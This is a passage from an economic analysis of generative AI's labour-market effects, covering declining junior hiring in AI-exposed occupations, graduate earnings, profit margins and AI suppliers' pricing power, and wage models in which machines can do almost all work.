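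The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over. It did not fall in occupations where users mostly work with Claude, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly there. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible for the decline, since most rival explanations would not predict it.

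The effect is much smaller in national data, which is a reason to doubt its size. In the ADP records, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap was only 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived.

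Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and when the researchers account for this, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from about 18 percentage points to nine. This adjustment is right if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates, but wrong if AI has hurt them because it has learned what universities teach. The true gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

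AI-exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the gap between them.

### Evidence from other countries

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find a similar pattern in French records (*Generative AI*, Banque de France, October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Contract terminations have fallen too. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively is no different from that at other firms, so the fall in hiring has roughly matched the fall in departures.

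French press coverage of the findings used more dramatic numbers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs. Neither number measures AI's effect on jobs. Some of the hiring would have disappeared anyway as the French economy slowed, and employers need fewer replacements when fewer people leave their jobs.

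The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar harm to the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* (2026) finds little effect on total US employment but growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations.

The best-known contrary result comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed significantly. The Danish and American results can both be right, because the Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents were common, and comparing people who already have jobs is a weak test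 of whether firms are hiring fewer newcomers.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the slump in occupations exposed to AI began then too. Job advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that employment started to fall later only because firms had stopped replacing people who left.

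This convincingly explains how the decline began, but not why it has continued. Workers who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 18 to 21 four years earlier, when few of them could have started a graduate job, so the gap among them reflects hiring decisions made since. That gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, and that accounting for this sensitivity barely changed their estimate. However, their measure of sensitivity comes mostly from industries that make goods, so it may understate how much interest rates affect office work.

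Many firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, but over-hiring doesn't explain the other 17. The decline extends beyond technology, where over-hiring was notorious, since leaving out computer occupations or technology firms makes little difference.

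Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a study by Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably after accounting for how many jobs people can do from home. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records and still found a link with AI. They also found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people rarely do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk.

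The two studies use different data and define junior workers differently, so neither is conclusive. AI and remote work also may not be separate causes. Journal du Net describes a link in France between how easily people can do a job remotely and how easily firms can automate it, and firms that adopted remote work early were later more likely to adopt AI.

AI explains a gap that keeps widening in 2026 better than interest rates or over-hiring do, but it probably accounts for only part of the 19%.

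### The missing office jobs

The effect on beginners may be adding up enough to show in the national totals. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a count by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the roughly 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

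Of the 1.5 million missing jobs, only 700,000 existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The other 800,000 are jobs employers would have added if the 2005–19 trend had continued, so that figure depends entirely on a trend that may be out of date. Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, notes that the American working-age population has stopped growing, so employment would probably have grown more slowly than in 2005–19 even without AI. The drop of 700,000 is more reliable because it does not depend on a trend.

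The study behind the count does not attribute the whole gap to AI either, and lists interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. One of its findings does point towards AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. The comparison period includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which may exaggerate the drop, but a general slump in hiring would have affected other industries too.

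In Lewis's model of a dual economy, the productive sector grows by drawing in workers from the rest of the economy. In the United States, the most productive sector is growing while its workforce shrinks and the rest of the economy adds jobs. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services produce more than 40% of American GDP and are still expanding, although they have been losing jobs since late 2022.

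But job counts do not show that workers moved from one side to the other. If an accountant retires and someone else is hired as a nurse, the totals change just as they would if the accountant had become a nurse. The 4.4 million new jobs are also not all in the lagging sector, because the rest of the economy is counted as everything outside white-collar work, including power stations and car factories, where output per worker can be very high.

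### Where young people end up instead

At the ADP firms, growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two thirds of young workers' losses in exposed ones. Of every 100 jobs, six disappeared from the exposed groups and four appeared in the others. The change came from new recruits, who were more likely to start in less exposed jobs. Young people already in exposed jobs did not move to less exposed work any more often than before. The payroll records don't show what happened to the people who would otherwise have held the two jobs that were not replaced. They may be at smaller firms, still at university or out of work.

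The best evidence on where young people go comes from *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a study of American graduates. The researchers measured exposure to AI by degree subject rather than by job. For each subject, they identified the occupations recent graduates held before ChatGPT and calculated how much of that work AI could do. A subject whose graduates mostly became programmers would score higher than one whose graduates mostly became nurses. The researchers then followed each subject's graduates in records that link degrees to later earnings.

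Studies based on occupations can miss losses when people change careers. In the ADP data, someone who trained as a programmer but now works in a shop counts as a shop worker, so the loss does not appear under programming. This design avoids that problem by classifying people by degree subject, which stays the same whatever first job they take.

*Graduating into Disruption* finds that, among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the earnings decline came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, as the idea of a dual economy predicts.

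A 13% loss is large but has precedent. American graduates who entered the labour market in a large recession between the 1970s and the early 2010s typically earned about 10% less in their first year, and most of that loss faded within seven years. AI's effect on new graduates could also fade as firms work out which beginners they still need, or it could last if the jobs those graduates would have moved up into have gone. The study covers only the start of their careers, so it cannot show which will happen.

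Other evidence suggests that graduates as a whole are not moving into worse jobs on a large scale. *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not require a degree has risen only slightly over three years and is lower than in 2017 or after the 2008–09 recession. The Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, found in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* that young graduates were not working outside their fields more often and that students were not avoiding subjects exposed to AI.

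Losses confined to a few subjects could easily disappear in an average for all graduates. A graduate who moves from a software company to a school's IT department still counts as having a graduate job, perhaps in the right field, but probably earns less. The think tanks' findings therefore limit how widespread the losses can be, but they don't rule out the losses in the most exposed subjects.

Students may change what they study in response to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs used data on where graduates work to score more than 180 subjects by their risk of automation. The bank thinks students are already responding. Such shifts have usually taken a few years, because students first have to see how older friends fare, but the bank suspects that publicity about AI is speeding them up. These shifts would ease competition for jobs exposed to automation, but they would also send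 more people into fields such as nursing, whose courses have limited places.

### Can older workers cross?

Mid-career workers have been fairly safe so far, but they would find it harder than graduates to start again. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, or 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly firms automate. Only about one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

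In McKinsey's forecast, about 60% of job growth would be in occupations in the top two fifths of the pay scale, especially in healthcare, construction and management. More than 70% of the decline would be in the bottom two fifths, largely in office support, retail and transport. But about 85% of growing jobs require a licence, certificate or other credential. An office clerk whose job disappears might find plenty of well-paid vacancies for nurses and electricians but not be qualified for any of them.

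A consultancy that sells advice on reorganising workforces has a reason to emphasise the scale of the change, and ten-year forecasts of occupations have often been wrong. But the barrier it identifies already exists and resembles the one Temin described between his two sectors. That barrier would also keep the Baumol effect from spreading the gains to people such as former clerks.

### What has happened to pay

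In ADP's payroll records, AI exposure has had little effect on base pay. For workers of every age who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Among young new hires, starting pay showed no clear link with exposure. Firms have adjusted by hiring fewer people at roughly the same pay, which is a necessary condition for people to queue for scarce jobs in Harris and Todaro's model. However, the records exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

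Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reach almost the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using data on actual use of Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations with heavy use than in the others, and employment did not change. The wage effect was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and absent among the highest earners.

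The two studies may agree about jobs, since Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations and the payroll study also finds little change when it combines all ages. They disagree about pay, and there is reason to be sceptical of Edlich and Slok's result. Service workers' pay rose unusually fast when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, so a return to normal pay growth after 2023 could look like an effect of AI. It would also be odd if AI had most hurt the wages of people whose work it can least easily do.

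Averages can also hide opposite changes within one occupation. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025), Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann model jobs as bundles of tasks and workers as having different mixes of skills. When AI takes over one task, the job shifts towards the others. In their simulation of the effects of language models, office workers who are best at processing information tend to leave and earn less. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating other people tend to stay and earn more, because they spend more time on what they do well.

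Suppose an office has two administrators who each earn $50,000. One is excellent at preparing reports and the other at handling clients. After AI takes over the reports, the client specialist earns $55,000 and the report specialist leaves for a job that pays $42,000. Payroll data for administrators would show a 10% rise in average pay, although the average for the two people has fallen by 3%. Pay in exposed occupations can therefore stay flat or rise while people who have left them lose substantially. However, Freund and Mann's result comes from a model, and nobody has yet followed enough people who left these occupations to test it.

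If people turned away by frontier firms crowd into less exposed work such as care, catering and the trades, pay there should fall behind. So far, demand for workers in these jobs seems strong. Levanon describes a shortage of blue-collar workers alongside high unemployment among young graduates. In September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Americans without degrees had one of their best job markets in years, according to Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*.

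That looks more like the Baumol effect than like crowding, but AI may have little to do with it. Immigration kept the American workforce growing until 2024, and Levanon expects changes in immigration policy to have a major effect on the job market. Fewer immigrants would make builders and carers scarce whether or not office hiring had slowed. Data centres also need electricians and builders, but most of that work ends when the buildings are finished. Researchers have not yet separated these causes, so a good job market for manual workers in 2026 does not show that they are benefiting from AI.

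### What a dual pattern would look like

The available data track people in jobs better than people who never got one. Payroll records include workers only once a firm hires them. The monthly survey behind the American unemployment rate does include people without work, but it has too few respondents to track 22-year-olds in particular occupations. The data may also miss new jobs that AI has created. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that official statistics capture jobs that emerge from new technologies poorly. If so, displacement would look larger relative to new tasks than it is.

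A temporary shock and a lasting divide look much the same in their first few years.

| Measure | If workers are adjusting | If the economy is becoming dual | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the sectors that use AI most | Hiring recovers as firms expand and new tasks appear | Output keeps growing but jobs do not | US white-collar jobs down by 700,000 since April 2023 |
| Earnings of people who could not get in | Catch up within several years | Stay lower | Down 13% at first for the most exposed graduates |
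| Pay in less exposed work | Rises as employers compete for staff | Lags as more people apply | Demand for manual workers is strong, for reasons that may not involve AI |
| Moves into frontier jobs later in a career | Common | Rare | Not yet known |

The second row will probably provide the earliest firm answer. Orr and colleagues use records of earnings one, five and ten years after graduation. People who graduated in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, will reach the five-year mark in 2028. If those with the most exposed degrees still earn much less by then, and still work in lower-paying industries, the slump in hiring will be hard to describe as temporary.

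## Who owns the gains: profits, wages and the suppliers of AI

Suppose an insurer pays $30 million a year to people who process claims, and AI can do the same work for a fee of $10 million. If rival insurers make the same $20 million saving and compete for customers, premiums fall and policyholders get most of it. If rivals can't match the saving, the insurer's shareholders keep it. If only one company sells AI good enough for the job, it can raise its fee to almost $30 million and take nearly all of the saving.

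Lower premiums would spread the gain to the rest of the economy. Without them, the gain stays in the frontier sector, and how long it stays there depends on the form it takes.

| How the frontier sector keeps the gain | What has to be true for this to last |
|---|---|
| The labour share falls because machines do more of the work | Machines take over tasks faster than new tasks appear, spending on machines does not shrink as they get cheaper, and few households own them |
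| Firms that use AI widen their profit margins | Rivals cannot copy them or enter the market, so prices do not follow costs down |
| AI suppliers charge high fees | Buyers have few suppliers to choose from, and paying the fee is still cheaper than going back to human workers |

### Higher pay from a smaller share

Pay can rise while the labour share falls if output per worker grows fast enough. An economy that produces $100,000 per worker and pays 60% of it to workers has an average wage of $60,000. If automation raises output per worker to $120,000 and cuts the labour share to 55%, the average wage rises by 10% to $66,000. Income from capital rises by 35%, from $40,000 to $54,000 per worker.

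Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the labour share in rich economies is usually above the level that maximises workers' pay, so more automation raises pay. They prove that this level depends only on the amount of capital per worker, assuming competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). For example, a warehouse with two forklifts gains little by organising its work around them, but a warehouse with fifty gains a lot, and some of that gain goes to the drivers.

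They then fitted a standard formula for output to US data for 1954 to 2019 and to data from 11 other industrialised countries for about 1995 to 2021. They estimate that the labour share was higher than the level that would maximise pay in all 12 countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise pay by 2.4%, and the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

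The size of these estimates is doubtful because it depends on the units of measurement. In the simplest version of the formula, output per hour is capital per hour raised to the power of one minus the labour share, and hourly pay is labour's share of that output. With $200 of capital for each hour worked, cutting the share from 60% to 50% raises hourly pay from 5.0 to 7.1. If an accountant records the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the same cut lowers pay from 0.32 to 0.22. The full version also accounts for how easily machines replace people, but it has the same problem. The argument that pay can rise as the labour share falls is sound, but the evidence that it generally does is weaker than the figures suggest.

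Competition matters even more. If the labour share falls because firms have gained the power to charge more, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall, since no rise in productivity offsets the loss. The effect of a falling share on wages therefore depends on whether AI makes firms more productive or protects them from rivals.

### Profits inside and outside technology

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo calculates that net profit margins, the share of revenue left after all costs, rose at the largest technology companies from about 15% in early 2023 to about 25% in early 2026. Margins at the other companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, stayed near 10% over the same period, according to MITSMR Middle East's *AI Productivity Gains Have Yet to Spread Beyond the Technology Sector*.

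Apollo has money at stake in these markets, but data companies report a similar gap. *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years* (Butters, 2026) uses figures from the financial data company FactSet. It reports a net profit margin of 29.1% for the information technology sector in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25.4% a year earlier. The average for the whole index was 13.4% with about half of the reporting season left, and later results raised it to 14.8%. *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026) attributes more than a third of the index's total profits to technology companies.

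The index's profit margin reached a record 15.7% in the second quarter, but Butters shows that it would have been 14.4% without Alphabet, Google's parent company, which recorded large gains on the value of its investments. Those gains did not come from using or selling AI that quarter. In health care, the margin fell from 8.1% to 6.3%.

Accounting rules can also make profits across the whole system look too high for a while, as Axios points out, because a chipmaker records its profit when it sells a chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make, and spreads the $10 billion over five years. In the first year, the chipmaker records $7 billion of profit and the cloud company records $2 billion of cost. Their combined profit rises by $5 billion even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips.

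If firms that use AI were keeping large savings, profit margins outside technology should be rising quickly. Slok finds them flat, which suggests that these firms have not kept large savings so far and that the extra profit is going to companies that sell AI and the equipment for it.

The third quarter of 2026 seemed to break this pattern. 樊 (2026), in *从Mag7到Lag7！四年来首次，科技七巨头盈利增速不及标普493*, reports that profits at seven technology giants, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, grew by 27.0% over the year, compared with 34.7% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. It was the first time the giants had lagged since late 2022. Laidley (2026), in *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You’re Big Tech*, reported the same reversal in early November.

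But the 493 include Micron, which makes memory chips for AI data centres and whose quarterly profit rose more than tenfold. They also include ExxonMobil and Chevron, which gained from the rise in oil prices during the war between the United States and Iran. 정 (2026), in *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in which Nvidia and Micron account for 34% of the expected increase in the index's profits, and ten companies for two thirds of it. Profits at the remaining companies were still on course to rise by a healthy 10%, but much of the apparent catch-up was a shift within the AI industry, from companies that buy chips to companies that make them.

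### Do leading users gain power over their markets?

Margins are an imperfect guide to market power because they also depend on interest, tax and one-off gains. Economists look instead at concentration, the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest firms, and at the markup, the price of a product relative to the cost of making one more unit.

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model an economy in which a firm must pay a fixed cost before it can use AI. When few firms use AI, those firms are large, and cheaper AI helps them take sales from the rest. As AI gets cheaper still, smaller firms can afford it and win back some of those sales. Concentration therefore rises and then falls, peaking in the model when about 15% of firms use AI. They put the American rate at about 18%, so further adoption should reduce the largest firms' share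 of sales.

If cheaper or better AI leads firms to adopt it, the average markup keeps rising because their costs fall by more than their prices. Small firms could then regain sales while customers still receive only part of the cost savings.

American data on listed companies fit this account loosely. Firooz and colleagues measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where AI use grew unusually fast (one standard deviation more than average), the largest firm's share of sales rose about eight percentage points more than elsewhere. This link disappeared between 2019 and 2025. Faster growth in AI use was associated with higher markups in both periods, by about 5% in the first and 4% in the second.

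The paper is an unfinished draft, and job advertisements are a crude measure of AI use. They capture companies that build AI products but miss businesses that only use them, such as a shop that subscribes to a chatbot. This may explain why *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper, reaches a milder conclusion. It finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted pre-chatbot AI. Markups did grow faster at firms that patent AI inventions, particularly in information and communications, where firms sell AI rather than just use it.

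### AI as an import with a price

If market power lies mainly with sellers of AI, the effect on everyone else depends on what those sellers charge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model AI as an imported input, like oil, in a small country that produces no AI, so the supplier's fees leave the country.

The country has two sectors, which both employ skilled and unskilled workers and sell only at home. Only the frontier sector can use AI, and it has many firms, each with its own version of the product. Firms that adopt AI need no unskilled workers, so these workers all move to the other sector, where each extra worker adds less output than the one before and pay falls. The frontier sector can't make up for this by exporting more and hiring again, and customers at home want each extra unit a little less.

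The displaced workers may lose at this point even if AI is fairly cheap, because their pay has fallen and cheaper products may not make up for it. If the supplier then raises its price moderately, they lose again. Products become more expensive, but no jobs return because using AI is still cheaper than hiring. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In ordinary trade models, the price rise would help displaced workers because firms would switch back to human workers.

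An example shows how much the price of AI can matter. Suppose one unit of a product takes one hour of skilled work at $40 an hour and two hours of unskilled work at $20 an hour, so it costs $80 to make. AI then replaces the unskilled workers, who move to the other sector and earn $15 an hour. Households spend half their income on the product, its price follows its cost, and skilled pay and all other prices stay the same.

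| AI fee per unit | Cost of making a unit | Unskilled hourly pay | Real pay compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | $80 | $20 | – |
| Free | $40 | $15 | 6% higher |
| $10 | $50 | $15 | 5% lower |
| $30 | $70 | $15 | 20% lower |

If AI is free, the displaced workers are better off despite a 25% pay cut, because the product's price halves. If AI costs $10, they lose a little, and if it costs $30, they lose four times as much, although their jobs and hourly pay are the same at both prices.

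The supplier cannot charge more than $30, because above that price firms would go back to paying two unskilled workers $15 each. Before AI arrived, the same two hours cost $40. AI pushes down wages, which makes workers cheaper to hire and lowers the most the supplier can charge. But Athey and Scott Morton find that a supplier without competitors will often charge that maximum. Firms that use AI are then barely better off than they would be without it, and most of the saving goes to the supplier.

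Double harm does not follow in every economy. Several things have to hold:

- People must spend a fairly large share of their income on products made with AI. Otherwise the higher fee hardly affects the cost of living.
- Skilled and unskilled workers must be able to replace each other reasonably well in the other sector. A higher AI fee shrinks the frontier sector and sends some skilled workers elsewhere. If they compete with the unskilled, everyone's pay suffers. If the two groups need each other, as surgeons and porters do, unskilled pay could rise.
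- The supplier's profits must not come back to the country's households. If they did, the extra income could offset some of the loss.

The conditions are even narrower if both sectors sell at fixed world prices. A higher AI price then reduces demand for unskilled workers by shrinking the frontier sector only if AI is so cheap that it replaces skilled workers as well, which leaves unskilled pay as a relatively large part of that sector's labour costs.

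Suppliers can also charge both a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access, such as an annual licence. The fixed fee keeps some firms from entering the market, so customers have less choice. If a government caps one fee, the supplier can raise the other.

The model is theoretical and has no estimates, and its main assumption, that a price rise brings no jobs back, is strict. In practice firms adopt AI task by task, and some would keep more staff if AI cost more. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), who study how an AI company should set prices if it cares about society as well as profit, reach a different conclusion about high prices. They find that a company focused on a stable labour market should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially when its product may displace low-paid workers. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. The two papers'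 conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a high price can slow displacement that has not happened yet but may only add to the cost of living once it has.

### How much power do the suppliers have?

So far, prices have moved in buyers' favour. The quality-adjusted price index for language models in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of companies developing these models rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. Three years ago, two companies offered the best quality available at some price. Now eight do, and a model usually holds such a position for only a few months.

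Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how much AI suppliers can charge. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. A supplier that doubled its prices would therefore risk losing every customer who could accept slightly older technology. The European think tank cep had expected a winner-takes-all market but now finds much stronger competition between model developers.

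Cheaper models do not always mean lower bills, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% but an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before.

Double harm begins with a period of cheap AI, so low prices today do not rule it out. Companies have reasons to keep prices low while they compete for customers. For example, Perplexity, an AI search company, gave students at some American colleges a year of free use. The harder test will come if a supplier raises its price after firms have rebuilt their work around it. Customers who can move to a rival or an open-weight model within weeks have little to fear, but a bank whose staff and software depend on one company's agents may need years to switch.

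The markets for the chips and cloud services that run AI models are more concentrated than the market for the models themselves. The OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for the specialised chips, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. An open-weight model costs nothing to download, but it still needs chips to run on. Model developers may therefore compete fiercely and earn little while the chipmaker that supplies them all earns a great deal. The profits at Nvidia and Micron fit this pattern.

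Model development could also become more concentrated. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points to strong economies of scale. Training a model is expensive, and the company with the most customers can spread that cost most thinly. The paper also warns that companies that own several stages of production may favour their own products. For instance, a cloud provider with its own model could charge rival developers more for computing power.

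The cost of data centres keeps most newcomers out. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are spending about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to 樊. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that total data-centre spending could reach $4 trillion by 2030.

This spending shows that investors expect large profits, which they may not get. The companies are borrowing to pay for it. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent more cash than it earned for the first time since it went public. If the companies build more data centres than customers need, they will have to compete by cutting prices, and much of the gain will go to the firms that rent computing power from them. A few well-financed companies might then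 buy up the failed ones and raise prices again. The evidence to late 2026 for lasting market power is much stronger in chips than in models.

### Why share ownership matters

However the frontier sector keeps its gains, they become income for company owners. In the earlier example, where wages rose by 10% and income from capital by 35%, a household that lives entirely on wages gains 10%, while one that gets half its income from wages and half from shares gains 22.5%. The gap between them widens even though no worker's pay has fallen behind.

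Pay inequality could shrink even as total inequality rose, if more of the country's income went to owners. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem to solve. AI closed about three quarters of the gap in performance between people with more and less education. If pay followed performance, graduates would lose some of their pay advantage.

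Leigh also cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Compounded over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $32,000 at 4% a year and about $57,000 at 6%, while a household with no savings gains nothing from the higher rate. The poorer half of Americans have about a sixth as much wealth as the richest 0.1%, so most of the gain from higher returns would go to people who are already rich.

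Ownership also matters in the double-harm model. Athey and Scott Morton assume that AI profits go abroad, but they note that this is also a useful approximation for a country whose own AI companies pay their profits to a small group. To a worker in Ohio who owns no shares, it makes little difference whether the fees go to shareholders in California or in another country. The profits raise US national income, but that worker could still suffer both harms.

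In Autor and Kausik's best case, workers invest some of their higher pay in shares and so receive part of the growing income from capital. This requires pay to rise enough for them to save, and saving is hardest for people AI has displaced. Autor and Kausik also cite Norway, which puts its oil profits into a national fund, so citizens benefit whether or not they own shares themselves. Such a fund matters more the further the labour share falls, and would matter most if wages made up almost none of national income.

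## What the models say if AI can do almost all work

If machines could do every job, people might still work and even earn more than they do now, but their share of national income would shrink towards zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives these results from a simple model. Other economists have changed its assumptions to find out which work might stay with people and how well it would pay.

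### What sets wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. In the model, matching a person at any task takes a finite amount of computing power, and the total available grows without limit. The model covers physical work by counting the energy machines use as part of computing power. For care work, Restrepo argues that an AI therapist that never tired and knew the patient perfectly could make up for the missing human touch, although it might need a huge amount of computing power.

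AGI makes it possible to automate any job, but some jobs may not be worth automating because the same computing power could do something else. The outcome depends on whether the economy needs more of the work to keep growing. It does need more bottleneck work, whose price would rise without limit if the amount stayed fixed. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising excessively. It may include the arts, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists.

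Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. The number of people is fixed, so any bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back the rest of the economy, as weak links do during partial automation. People either work alongside machines on bottlenecks or do supplementary work.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and needs both paperwork and repairs. Each worker can do one unit of either, and output is 40 × √(paperwork × repairs). Without AI, 50 people do each task, output is 2,000 and everyone earns 20. AI then arrives that needs one unit of computing power to match a person at paperwork and four units to match a person at repairs. Everyone moves to repairs, where a person saves the most computing power. Once there is enough computing power for machines to help with repairs too,

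output = 10 × (computing power + 4 × number of workers).

An extra unit of computing power adds 10 to output. A worker does what four units would do and therefore earns 40.

| Computing power | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20 | 100% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 40 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 40,000 | 40 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 400,000 | 40 | 1% |

The wage doubles and then stays at 40 however large the economy becomes. In Restrepo's model, people who work alongside machines earn the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. People in supplementary work earn less than that, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable. If machines needed ten units of computing power, worth 100, to match a comedian, the comedian would earn less than 100.

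Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. All the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, and might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. If matching a person took as much computing power as a brain has, total computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to equal eight billion people. The labour share could therefore stay high for some time after AGI arrived. It would fall sooner if machines needed far less computing power than a brain.

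### Why total pay need not fall

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose the wage in the example fell to 15. Ten workers could leave, split the paperwork and repairs as people used to, and produce 20 each, so employers would have to pay at least 20 to keep them. The wage stays at 20 if machines need the same computing power for both tasks. It rises if one task needs more computing power than the other, because people can then specialise in that task.

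The proof assumes constant returns to scale, so that ten people can produce a tenth of what 100 did. It also assumes competitive markets, whereas the AI supplier in Athey and Scott Morton's model can set its own price. And it applies only to a group with the old mix of skills. Ten clerks who cannot do repairs could not rebuild the old economy on their own, so clerks could lose while workers as a whole gained.

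Land and energy are a more serious problem. The ten workers who leave would need land and power, and would have to outbid data centres and automated farms for them. Suppose they produce 200 and used to pay 50 in rent, which left them 15 each. If AI pushed the rent up to 150, they would have only 5 each, and employers would no longer have to pay 15 to keep them. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails in this case. Wages and rents combined would still be at least as high as before, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

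Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic. It argues that technological progress will eventually slow and leave land and energy as the main constraints. Its author guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The mechanism is plausible, but the timing depends on how much energy machines need and how quickly people can build power stations.

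Scarce land could also slow the growth of computing power, and with it the fall in the labour share. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that capital can dwarf labour only if its return always exceeds the cost of wear and obsolescence plus the return that savers demand. Rapid progress makes this harder, because new AI makes last year's obsolete. A data centre whose equipment loses a quarter of its value each year must earn more than 25% a year before its owners gain anything. This is a good reason to doubt that the labour share will reach zero, but it does not rule out a fall to 10%.

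### How the speed of change affects pay

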